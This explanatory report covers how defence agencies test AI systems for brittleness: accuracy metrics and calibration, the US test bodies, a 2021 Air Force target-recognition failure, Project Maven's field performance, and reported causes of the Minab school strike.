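# How defence agencies test AI systems for brittleness

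## What brittleness means and who tests military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer uncrewed craft, predict which parts will break and sort intelligence reports. By February 2026, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) had counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Before troops depend on any of these systems, somebody has to find out whether it works and under what conditions it fails. This is called test and evaluation, which means collecting evidence on how a system performs and using it to judge whether the system is fit for its purpose.

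Brittleness, a particular problem for testers of AI, is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ slightly from those for which engineers trained or tuned a system. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of target-recognition software that does very well in clear weather and fails in fog. Fog is a slight change in the sense that a soldier looking at the same hazy image would probably still see a truck in it.

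Brittleness differs from ordinary error because a brittle system's error rate on the test range does not hold in the field, so a commander cannot rely on it for planning. Every detector makes some mistakes in the conditions it was built for, but a commander who knows how often can plan around them. Browne and Bailey imagine a system with a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions, which might be tolerable in a tool that only makes recommendations and intolerable in one that controls a weapon.

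Bias is a consistent tendency to make a particular kind of error. A detector might miss one type of lorry more often than the others, both on the range and in the field, because its training images contained few of them. Testers can find that on familiar data if they break the score down by type of lorry, but they find brittleness only when they change the conditions. A gap in the training data can cause both. A software crash is easier to notice than brittleness because the program stops, whereas a brittle model keeps running and returns wrong answers in the same format as right ones. Any warning has to come from the confidence score attached to the answer, which helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

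### Why learned models are prone to it

In a conventional warning system, engineers write the rules, such as one that sounds an alarm when a radar contact is descending and exceeds a certain speed. A reviewer can read the rule and work out which inputs will trigger it. AI-enabled systems instead "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data", according to *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for operational tests of AI. A buyer can specify that such a system must find, say, nine tanks out of ten, but cannot list the inputs on which it will do so, because nobody wrote the rule that the model applies. If every tank in the training images stood on sand, the colour of the ground may affect the model's output as much as the shape of the hull, and good scores on more pictures of tanks on sand would not reveal this.

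Testers of older equipment cannot test every condition, but they can use theory to predict results between the conditions they do test. If they fire a gun at two elevations, they can use ballistics to estimate what will happen in between. The Pentagon's developmental test office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine learning lacks an underlying theory to support this kind of inference, and that small variations in input often produce chaotic changes in output. A model that passes in light haze and in heavy rain may still fail in drizzle.

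The same difficulty undermines the Pentagon's usual measure of maturity, a scale of technology readiness levels from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A successful demonstration covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The result also cannot safely be assumed to hold for the next version, because training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, as the Department of Defense manual notes.

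### Four sources of failure

Failures in the field have at least four sources. The examples here are illustrations, not reported incidents.

Brittleness is plainest when conditions change. Browne and Bailey describe a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain that struggles when a force deploys it in jungle. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift can be gradual. Elliott (2022), then test chief of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), warned in a set of slides titled *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* that drifting data would degrade fielded systems over time. An opponent could cause such a shift by replacing an old fleet of lorries with a new model.

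Deliberate deception is worse, because an opponent is looking for the model's weaknesses. An army might paint its tanks in a pattern that makes a recognition model label them as something else, even though a person would still recognise them as tanks. This is an adversarial input, meaning one that someone has altered or arranged to make a model err. Weather causes such an error by chance, perhaps once in ten thousand images, but an opponent who discovers the weakness can cause the error every day.

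A model that works well alone can fail if it is poorly integrated with the rest of the system. For example, engineers who trained a detector on large servers may have to compress it or convert it to another format to run it on a drone's small computer, and either step can change its outputs. The 2024 manual requires testers to consider those effects. Elliott's integration checklist adds more basic checks, such as whether the machines can exchange data and whether several applications can run side by side without interfering with each other.

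Operators can also misuse a system or trust it too much. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry about language models that write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. An officer may approve a well-written list without checking it, and a wrong coordinate could then lead to a strike on the wrong building. Elliott's slides also list "off-label" use, where operators give a system a job that nobody tested it for, and under-trust, where they ignore a system that would have helped them.

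An installation fault or a careless officer can turn a small weakness in the model into a serious failure, though neither is itself brittleness. A tester who has only the model and a folder of images will miss both problems. Finding them requires testing the whole system with its users, known as the human-machine team.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Much of the public argument over military AI is about a single percentage, usually called accuracy, which can show little about how a system performs. Suppose testers cut some aerial photographs into 1,000 tiles, of which 100 contain one vehicle each and 900 are empty. A detector flags 120 tiles. Eighty contain a vehicle and 40 are false alarms.

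Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, which here is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is 80 out of 120, or about 67 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are correct. The detector found 80 vehicles and correctly passed over 860 empty tiles, so it was right 940 times in 1,000, or 94 per cent.

Now suppose fog covers the same ground, and the detector finds only 30 of the vehicles but raises as many false alarms as before.

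| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found, of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Empty tiles correctly passed over, of 900 | 860 | 860 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| Precision | 67% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 89% |

In fog, the detector now misses most of the vehicles, but its accuracy has fallen by only five points because 90 per cent of the tiles are empty and it still labels most of those correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 90 per cent, which is higher than this one scores in fog.

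Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the mission. People searching for missile launchers before they fire need high recall and will tolerate false alarms, while people choosing what to bomb need precision. Developers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by changing the model's confidence threshold for raising an alarm, so a claim about either number means little without the other. The 2024 manual lists all three measures, along with robustness against adversarial inputs, as examples of what testers should evaluate.

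### Who tests in the United States

U.S. defence agencies distinguish two kinds of test. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. Operational tests check whether the system helps users do their mission. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

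The detector in the example could pass one and fail the other. It would meet a specification that called for 80 per cent recall in clear weather. But if one alarm in three is false, a crew with thirty seconds per image might do better with the detector switched off.

The developer, usually a contractor, tests first and knows the model best. Congress has limited contractors' role in the later stages. For major programmes, the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own system, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. It also bars a contractor that helped develop the system from helping to set the criteria for judging it. A developer can still withhold data. Browne and Bailey warn that without the right contract clauses on data, the military may own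 a model that it can neither inspect nor update.

Developmental testers work for the services (in the Air Force, chiefly the Air Force Test Center), and an office under the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sits above them. The under secretary must approve the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes under the office's oversight, and can delay a programme by refusing. For the other programmes under that oversight, the under secretary analyses the data and advises whoever makes the decision. The office has mostly offered guidance on AI. It issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. It has no formally approved policy on the subject yet, so its website refers testers to guidebooks.

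Each service also has an operational test agency, separate from its equipment buyers, that plans and runs the operational tests. For smaller programmes, the agency decides how many units the service must buy for testing. The service must send the results promptly to the Pentagon's operational test office, so it is not allowed to withhold poor results for a system it wanted.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest powers of any body described here. Congress created it in 1983. According to the watchdog group POGO, weapons such as the M16 rifle had previously reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director is independent of the department's buyers, may send observers to any operational test, may see any record the work requires, and can go to the Secretary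 of Defense without anyone's approval. By law, the office may advise on developmental tests but not run them.

Operational testing of a major programme may not begin until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The department then cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must also have received the report. A study based only on computer simulation or paperwork does not meet the requirement for an initial operational test.

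The law requires a report but does not require it to be favourable, so the Secretary may still buy a weapon after reading that it is unsuitable. Troops can also receive a system before the production decision, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards.

The office has even less control over the testing of AI. The defence act of December 2025 created an alternative route for programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that start after its passage, which appears to include much new military AI. Under the terms in the U.S. Code notes, these programmes need no initial operational test, and the director may not require a particular test plan or prior approval of tests. The director keeps unrestricted access to the raw test data and must still evaluate it independently. Testing requirements set by Pentagon policy rather than statute are easier to remove.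 Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, set up under the department's AI strategy of January 2026, that can waive them. The office has also had fewer staff since the cuts of 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one of the department's fast-track routes.

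The Pentagon formed CDAO in 2022 from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and other offices. Its assurance staff work on AI assurance, the arguments and evidence that justify confidence in an AI system for a stated use. According to Elliott, they build shared software for running tests, fund research on methods, and write frameworks so that testers with no AI background can make a reasonable first attempt at a test plan. The 2024 manual makes CDAO responsible for issuing policy and guidance and coordinating common tools. The duties it lists do not include approving test plans or stopping a system from being fielded.

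GAO describes the same division of labour for the department's Responsible AI policy, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Some of that guidance has little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the 2021 memorandum underlying the policy that "it's not a department instruction", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). CDAO has also ranked lower in the department since August 2025, when it began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary.

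### What the public can see

Outsiders see only part of what these bodies find because many results are classified. The main exception is the operational test office's annual report, which by law must have an unclassified version. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. The department said it did this to strengthen operational security, but POGO thinks it breaks the law. The files were still at their old addresses in mid-August, and POGO has posted links to them.

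The GAO report of October 2026 shows how limited the remaining evidence can be. GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally. KJZZ calls this a rare look inside such projects, and it probably is, but the answers come from insiders and cover ten projects, some at an early stage, out of several hundred.

Other failures are public only because an official mentioned them, often without giving the size or conditions of the test. One of the best-known American examples, the failure of an Air Force target-recognition system, became public through an official's remarks in 2021. Test units publish failures selectively, and officials may be more willing to discuss a fault that engineers have already fixed, or one that supports the case for more testing. The published cases are therefore evidence of how military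 AI fails, but not of how often, and a system with no published failures may have no published tests.

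## The Air Force target-recognition test of 2021

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles in sensor data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's first data came from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the overhead data, while its own confidence suggested about 90 per cent accuracy. He called it "confidently wrong" and said the Air Force had given it the wrong training data.

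Simpson reported the test but probably did not run it. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Major General Daniel L. Simpson*, describes a senior intelligence post at the Pentagon with duties in policy, planning and oversight. Defense One says only that he spoke on a Monday. He was probably speaking at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference on 6 December, where Scrinopskie's photograph *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (2021) shows him on stage.

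### What is missing from the account

The Air Force does not appear to have published a report on the test. The press account gives no sample size and does not identify the model or the unit that tested it. It gives no score for the oblique data, only a remark that the program did well in perfect conditions, so outsiders cannot calculate how far performance fell.

If the program got five of 20 independent images right, its true success rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent. If it got 500 of 2,000 right, the range would shrink to roughly 23 to 27 per cent, provided the images were not near-identical frames from one flight. The finding of overconfidence is more certain than the 25 per cent figure, because even a true rate of 50 per cent would be far below the program's 90 per cent confidence.

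"Accurate" is vague too, since Simpson could have meant precision, recall or accuracy in the strict sense. The 90 per cent figure could be an average of the system's confidence scores or Simpson's rounded impression of them.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once. The images may have had little in common, although Defense One calls the change a subtle tweak and a human analyst might agree. To find the cause of the failure, testers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by flying the original sensor directly over a single missile. Public collections of aerial images also mix up the possible causes of failure, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), which uses artificially generated images to separate them.

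Later retellings have made the result sound more conclusive than it was. A 2026 article in Military Times describes the 25 per cent figure as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One's report describes a test of an experimental program and doesn't mention real conditions.

### Why an overhead view could defeat the model

Nobody outside the project knows which features the program relied on, but the general mechanism is well understood. During training, software adjusts a model's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images. Any feature that helps to separate missiles from everything else can influence the output. In an oblique view, that might be the long side of the missile, its pointed nose, the row of wheels on the launcher or the shadow beneath it. If the training images include no overhead views, training does not favour features that would also be visible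 from above.

From overhead, the launcher's body hides its wheels, and the missile's side profile is not visible. The visible shape may be a narrow rectangle, much like the roof of a lorry or a length of pipe. A different sensor can also change the image's sharpness and contrast. If every training image showed only one missile, several parked side by side could be even harder to recognise.

Newer detectors have the same problem. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models that look for whatever object a user names in words. Models trained on ground-level photographs had learned to recognise objects by side features, such as car wheels and building facades, which a camera pointing straight down cannot see. On one fairly clean set of aerial images, a detector reached an F1 score of 0.53 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). On another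 set, with densely clustered objects, the score was 0.12. One model did 15 times better when the researchers offered it only the few categories present in each image instead of all 80, because it could pick up relevant features but could not match them to the right name in a long list.

*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared detectors on drone images and found that they did better on views from straight above than on slanted views, because objects hid each other less. Overhead images are therefore not harder in themselves, and the difficulty comes from training on one view and testing on another. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two standard detectors lost 30 and 50 per cent of their performance between ground-level and aerial datasets. A fall from good performance to 25 per cent would be at or beyond the worse end of that range,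 which is plausible if the sensor and the number of targets added to the effect of the angle.

Simpson's example appears to be what specialists call a covariate shift, in which the input looks different but the correct label is still one the model was trained on. A missile seen from above, for instance, should still be labelled a missile. The program could therefore in principle have given the right answer, and more varied training data might have helped. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that was absent from training, such as a new type of launcher, so none of the model's labels is correct.

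Such data can be hard to get. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic images, but *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors* notes that these introduce their own distribution shift because they differ from real ones.

### Why the confidence score gave no warning

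A common type of classifier calculates a raw score for each possible label, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It reports the largest share as its confidence. Suppose the only labels are "missile" and "lorry", and an overhead image produces raw scores of 3.2 and 1.0 respectively. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving about 24.5 and 2.7. "Missile" therefore gets 24.5 out of 27.2, or 90 per cent.

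That figure only compares the two labels with each other, so it can be high even when the image resembles nothing in the training data. If the roof of a lorry has a feature that distinguished missiles from lorries in the oblique images, the model can label it a missile with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other.

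A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is correct, so about 900 of 1,000 detections at 90 per cent confidence should be correct. With Simpson's figures, only 250 would be, so the model's confidence would exceed its accuracy by 65 percentage points.

Researchers usually summarise such gaps as expected calibration error. They sort a model's outputs into bins by stated confidence, measure the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. Here all the detections fall into one bin, so the error is 0.65.

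An obvious precaution is to accept only high-confidence detections. If every detection has a confidence score of exactly 90 per cent, a cut-off of 80 per cent accepts all 750 errors, while a cut-off of 95 per cent rejects everything, including the 250 correct answers. Real scores vary, so suppose instead that half the detections score 95 per cent and half score 85 per cent, which gives the same average.

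| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 140 | 360 |
| 85% | 500 | 110 | 390 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

Keeping only the detections at 95 per cent confidence raises the share that are correct from 25 to 28 per cent, but it discards 110 correct detections and keeps 360 errors. A cut-off works only if correct detections tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and a change of conditions can remove that tendency. A cut-off also cannot recover missiles the program never detected, because they have no confidence score.

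Engineers can correct overconfidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant, which engineers choose by checking the model against labelled images. A constant chosen using oblique images, on which the program did well, might have left its stated confidence on overhead images close to 90 per cent. With labelled overhead images, engineers could have lowered that confidence, which would have warned the operator. The 750 wrong labels would have stayed wrong, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which label ranks first.

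This weakness was already known in 2021. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a 2026 paper, traces the finding that modern networks are often overconfident to Guo and colleagues in 2017. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections made after training were not enough when the data shifted.

### Lohn's case for measuring failure in unfamiliar conditions

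Fifteen months before Simpson spoke, Lohn argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) that testers should estimate how often a model fails on data unlike its training data. He started from the safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment, many of which sort systems into levels by tolerable failure rate. In aviation, these rates range from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion for the most critical. Lohn conceded that some standards do not set such rates for software, and he used them as a rough guide.

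Even on familiar data, AI fell far short of failing only once in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of 2020 chose the right label for somewhat under 90 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. At that failure rate, a system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, could make only one error in 36 million images. Independent back-ups, for instance, can make a system more reliable than its parts, but the gap is very large.

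More importantly, Lohn argued that developers usually measure the failure rate on images set aside at random from the collection they used for training, so the result applies in the field only if conditions there resemble that collection. He therefore proposed sorting conditions into levels of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside the distribution. Testers would estimate how often a system will encounter each level and how often it fails there.

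Suppose a detector fails on 5 per cent of familiar images and 75 per cent of overhead ones. If one image in a hundred is overhead, its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 5 plus 0.01 × 75, or about 6 per cent. If a new drone makes half the images overhead, the same model's failure rate rises to 40 per cent, which a commander could not have predicted from the 6 per cent figure alone.

Lohn considered whether a system could detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a person. That works for some driver-assistance systems, but a military system with jammed communications may be unable to reach anyone. A car without a steering wheel also can't hand over control, and must still either swerve or continue. For such systems, someone must know how well the model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

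Lohn also doubted that "brittle" was the right word. He applied ten kinds of degradation, including blur, noise and darkening, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ten levels of severity, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though some combinations produced a steeper fall. Simpson's result looks more abrupt, but he reported only two conditions, so performance might have fallen steadily as the camera moved from oblique to overhead. Lohn's experiment degraded familiar views and did not test a change of viewpoint.

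The obvious objection to Lohn's proposal is that testers cannot sample conditions nobody has foreseen. They can assign a failure rate to "very far" inputs only by inventing examples, and the next unforeseen conditions may be nothing like them. How often each kind of input will occur in war is also uncertain, because an opponent may change tactics after finding a weakness.

The objection shows that no single number can cover everything a system might meet, but it doesn't justify leaving out conditions that someone could have foreseen. The Air Force already had a sensor that looked almost straight down, or at least data from one, so testers could have measured performance at several angles before anyone relied on the program. The test Simpson described may have been doing this. For untested conditions, it is safer to restrict where the system may operate, which Lohn mentions as a way to reduce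 risk when a component is unreliable.

### What later research adds

A detector that flagged any unfamiliar input would partly answer the objection, because testers would not need to foresee those inputs. Li and colleagues tried this with 14 image models, using several measures of the models' uncertainty. They set each measure's threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed.

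They argue that uncertainty about a label differs from unfamiliarity. A model can have low confidence in its label for a familiar photograph that contains two objects, and high confidence in its label for a strange one. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, but a model may not represent differences that did not help with its original task. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one such method could barely distinguish dogs from the familiar images.

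Training a model on examples of "anything else" helps it flag unfamiliar inputs only when they resemble those examples. In one experiment, researchers found that a model trained with cups and skyscrapers as unfamiliar examples could flag bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models did better, but even the largest they tested made errors that no choice of scoring method could remove. They also warn that some training methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs reduce accuracy on covariate shifts. For Simpson's missiles, a correct label would be more useful than an alarm on every overhead image.

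Calibration has improved more clearly. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or new locations for wildlife cameras. Models adapted from foundation models, which developers have already trained on very large datasets, stayed better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Averaging the outputs of several models also helped. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data.

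Part of the improvement may come from errors that cancel out. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent vision models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. A shift in the images usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets some of that underconfidence. A large enough shift could still make the models overconfident.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method had lower calibration error than most rivals on two sets of artificially corrupted photographs, at every level of shift tested. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that results on such images do not always carry over to real shifts, and they found that several recent methods offered no reliable gain over simpler ones.

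Simpson's figures therefore describe an experimental program from 2021 and are a poor estimate of how a current military detector would perform. A newer model might well report lower confidence on the overhead images. Its accuracy on the missiles would depend on its training data, and none of these calibration studies used images of missiles.

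## Project Maven, a system tested while in use

Unlike the Air Force program, which was still an experiment when it failed on overhead images, Project Maven gave troops its first models in 2017, the year it began. Engineers have kept changing the models since. Testers had to judge software that soldiers were already using, sometimes in places that looked very different from the training images.

Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) points out that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. He also acknowledges that project leaders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

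### From drone video to target lists

Maven began with the narrow job of helping analysts review drone video, because the military was filming more than they could watch. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people watched the video all day and still missed a lot. For $120,000, a start-up trained a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

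The team met that deadline in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it. Kraus recounts that during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Google, one of the first contractors, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Col. Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted a single digital map on which a user could click a dot and get its coordinates. He took the idea to the data-analysis company Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System.

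Maven's vision models look for vehicles, people and other objects in drone and satellite images. The platform shows the results on a map together with intercepted signals and other feeds, about 179 in all, according to Bateman and Manson. Staff can build a target from what they see there. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the software can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways of striking them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. The Air Force Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

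"Maven" can mean a vision model, Palantir's platform or a language model inside it. A commander who works from the map depends on all of them, but each can fail separately. For example, a vision model that finds every lorry in a photograph cannot detect that a database entry about the building next door is seven years old.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. All the US armed services now use Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans, and pushed every service to adopt it by September.

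### How Maven's testers worked

Jane Pinelis, a statistician, was Maven's first director of test and evaluation. According to *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a biography from the aerospace engineers' institute AIAA, she had earlier managed scientists who helped the Pentagon's operational test office design tests and analyse the results. At Maven she directed developmental testing of models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and natural language processing.

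Testers need a different scoring method for each kind of model. They can compare a vision model's output with an image on which people have already marked the vehicles. A text can have many acceptable translations, so someone has to decide which mistakes matter. With facial recognition, the number of false matches depends heavily on how many people are on the list being searched. A model that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 will produce about five false matches each time it compares a face with a list of 50,000 people.

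Her team also developed metrics for different levels of testing, though the biography does not name the levels. Besides the developmental tests, she oversaw operational tests and tests of the human-machine team. These last tests can show whether analysts correct the model's mistakes or accept them.

The team then used these results to recommend to Maven's leaders which models to field. The leaders could presumably overrule the team. Public accounts do not appear to record how often they did, or any model that the testers kept out of use. CSIS's *Jane Pinelis* lists her next post as the first chief of AI assurance at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and then at CDAO.

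Sean Batir, a later chief technology officer of Maven who now works for Amazon's cloud business, described part of the testing procedure in *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*, a podcast from INSA, an association of intelligence professionals. The government gave all its vendors the same set of expected outputs, and a separate company ran the tests, to stop any vendor from making its own product look best. Chitra Sivanandam, one of the hosts, objected that testers must know roughly what to expect beforehand, whereas the dangerous cases are those in which unsuitable data has an effect nobody predicted. Batir suggested that vendors and officials work through such scenarios in classified rooms. He had earlier recommended test beds, where testers deliberately alter the incoming data to see how a model behaves.

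When Maven's models performed poorly, its staff collected more data. The best-documented case is Ukraine, where the models of early 2022 were not adapted to snow or tanks. Bateman and Manson describe a "tremendous effort" in which the Americans gathered more satellite images, rang Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the models started to find things. The work was laborious, since training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book.

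Overnight retraining gives testers very little time. Training a model on snowy images can make it worse on desert ones, so a careful tester would keep the old desert images and test every new version on them. Maven may have done this, but the published accounts mention only the improvement in Ukraine and give no score from before or after the retraining.

Synthetic images might have filled some of the gaps. Batir said that Maven had examined synthetic data before he joined and decided that it was "not the right path". The programme's current use of such data is classified.

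### The accuracy figures of 2024

Bloomberg published accuracy figures for Maven in 2024, and the Air Force Times was still quoting them two years later. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

The Air Force Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data but does not say how the testers obtained them. It does not give the kind of object, the number of images or the date of the test, or say whether the analysts saw the same images as the software or had longer to look at them. It also gives no human score for bad weather. Fog and snow hamper people too, so the figures do not show how much the gap between the analysts and the software widened.

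"Correctly identify" could also refer to recall or precision. The Somali figure measures precision, so if the 60 per cent is closer to recall, the two numbers cannot show whether Maven improved in between.

A model can help an analyst who scores higher than it does. Suppose both figures apply to the same 100 vehicles. An analyst working alone identifies 84 and misses 16. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's, it will identify about ten of those 16, and the pair could reach 94 if the analyst recognises every correct suggestion and rejects every wrong one. An analyst who approved every suggestion would score 60, down from 84 without the software. Manson's book quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

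Manson also reports what looks like a plain case of brittleness. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is a real example of the problem Browne and Bailey imagined, in which a model for the desert struggles in the jungle. A person watching the same video would hardly notice the difficulty. In Ukraine, the algorithms also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The success rates are again given without a sample size, but they at least link a fall in performance to a change of background.

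Maven's algorithms had looked for tanks and similar objects in satellite images. Engineers later tried to adapt them to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. Bateman and Manson report that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort then partly stalled because the software was hard to fit to several types of drone and the algorithms never arrived on time.

These figures all date from 2024 or earlier. Vendors have had at least two years since then to retrain the vision models, so the figures are weak evidence of how the versions in use today perform. Nobody appears to have published a newer score on the same measure, and the programme does not seem to have responded publicly to the old ones.

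### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By late March it had hit 7,800, according to Bateman and Manson. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days, which may include several strikes on the same target.

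Accounts differ on how many of these targets AI chose. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Centcom used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson describes a smaller role, in which the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, told him that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that the military has compiled over decades. These accounts may be compatible, since software could rank 1,000 sites from an old list in a day without discovering any of them.

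The gain in speed is less disputed. GZERO Media (2026), relying on Manson, puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 with them. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check each one against the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Maven, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

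### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess.

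The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not released its report. The fullest account of its findings is a Bloomberg article, published in the Los Angeles Times, based on anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the inquiry. Several other outlets have repeated the account without independently confirming it.

**Outdated data** is the best-supported cause. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. A US analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement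 is years late. Centcom officers then drew up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary inquiry reported by The New York Times (2026).

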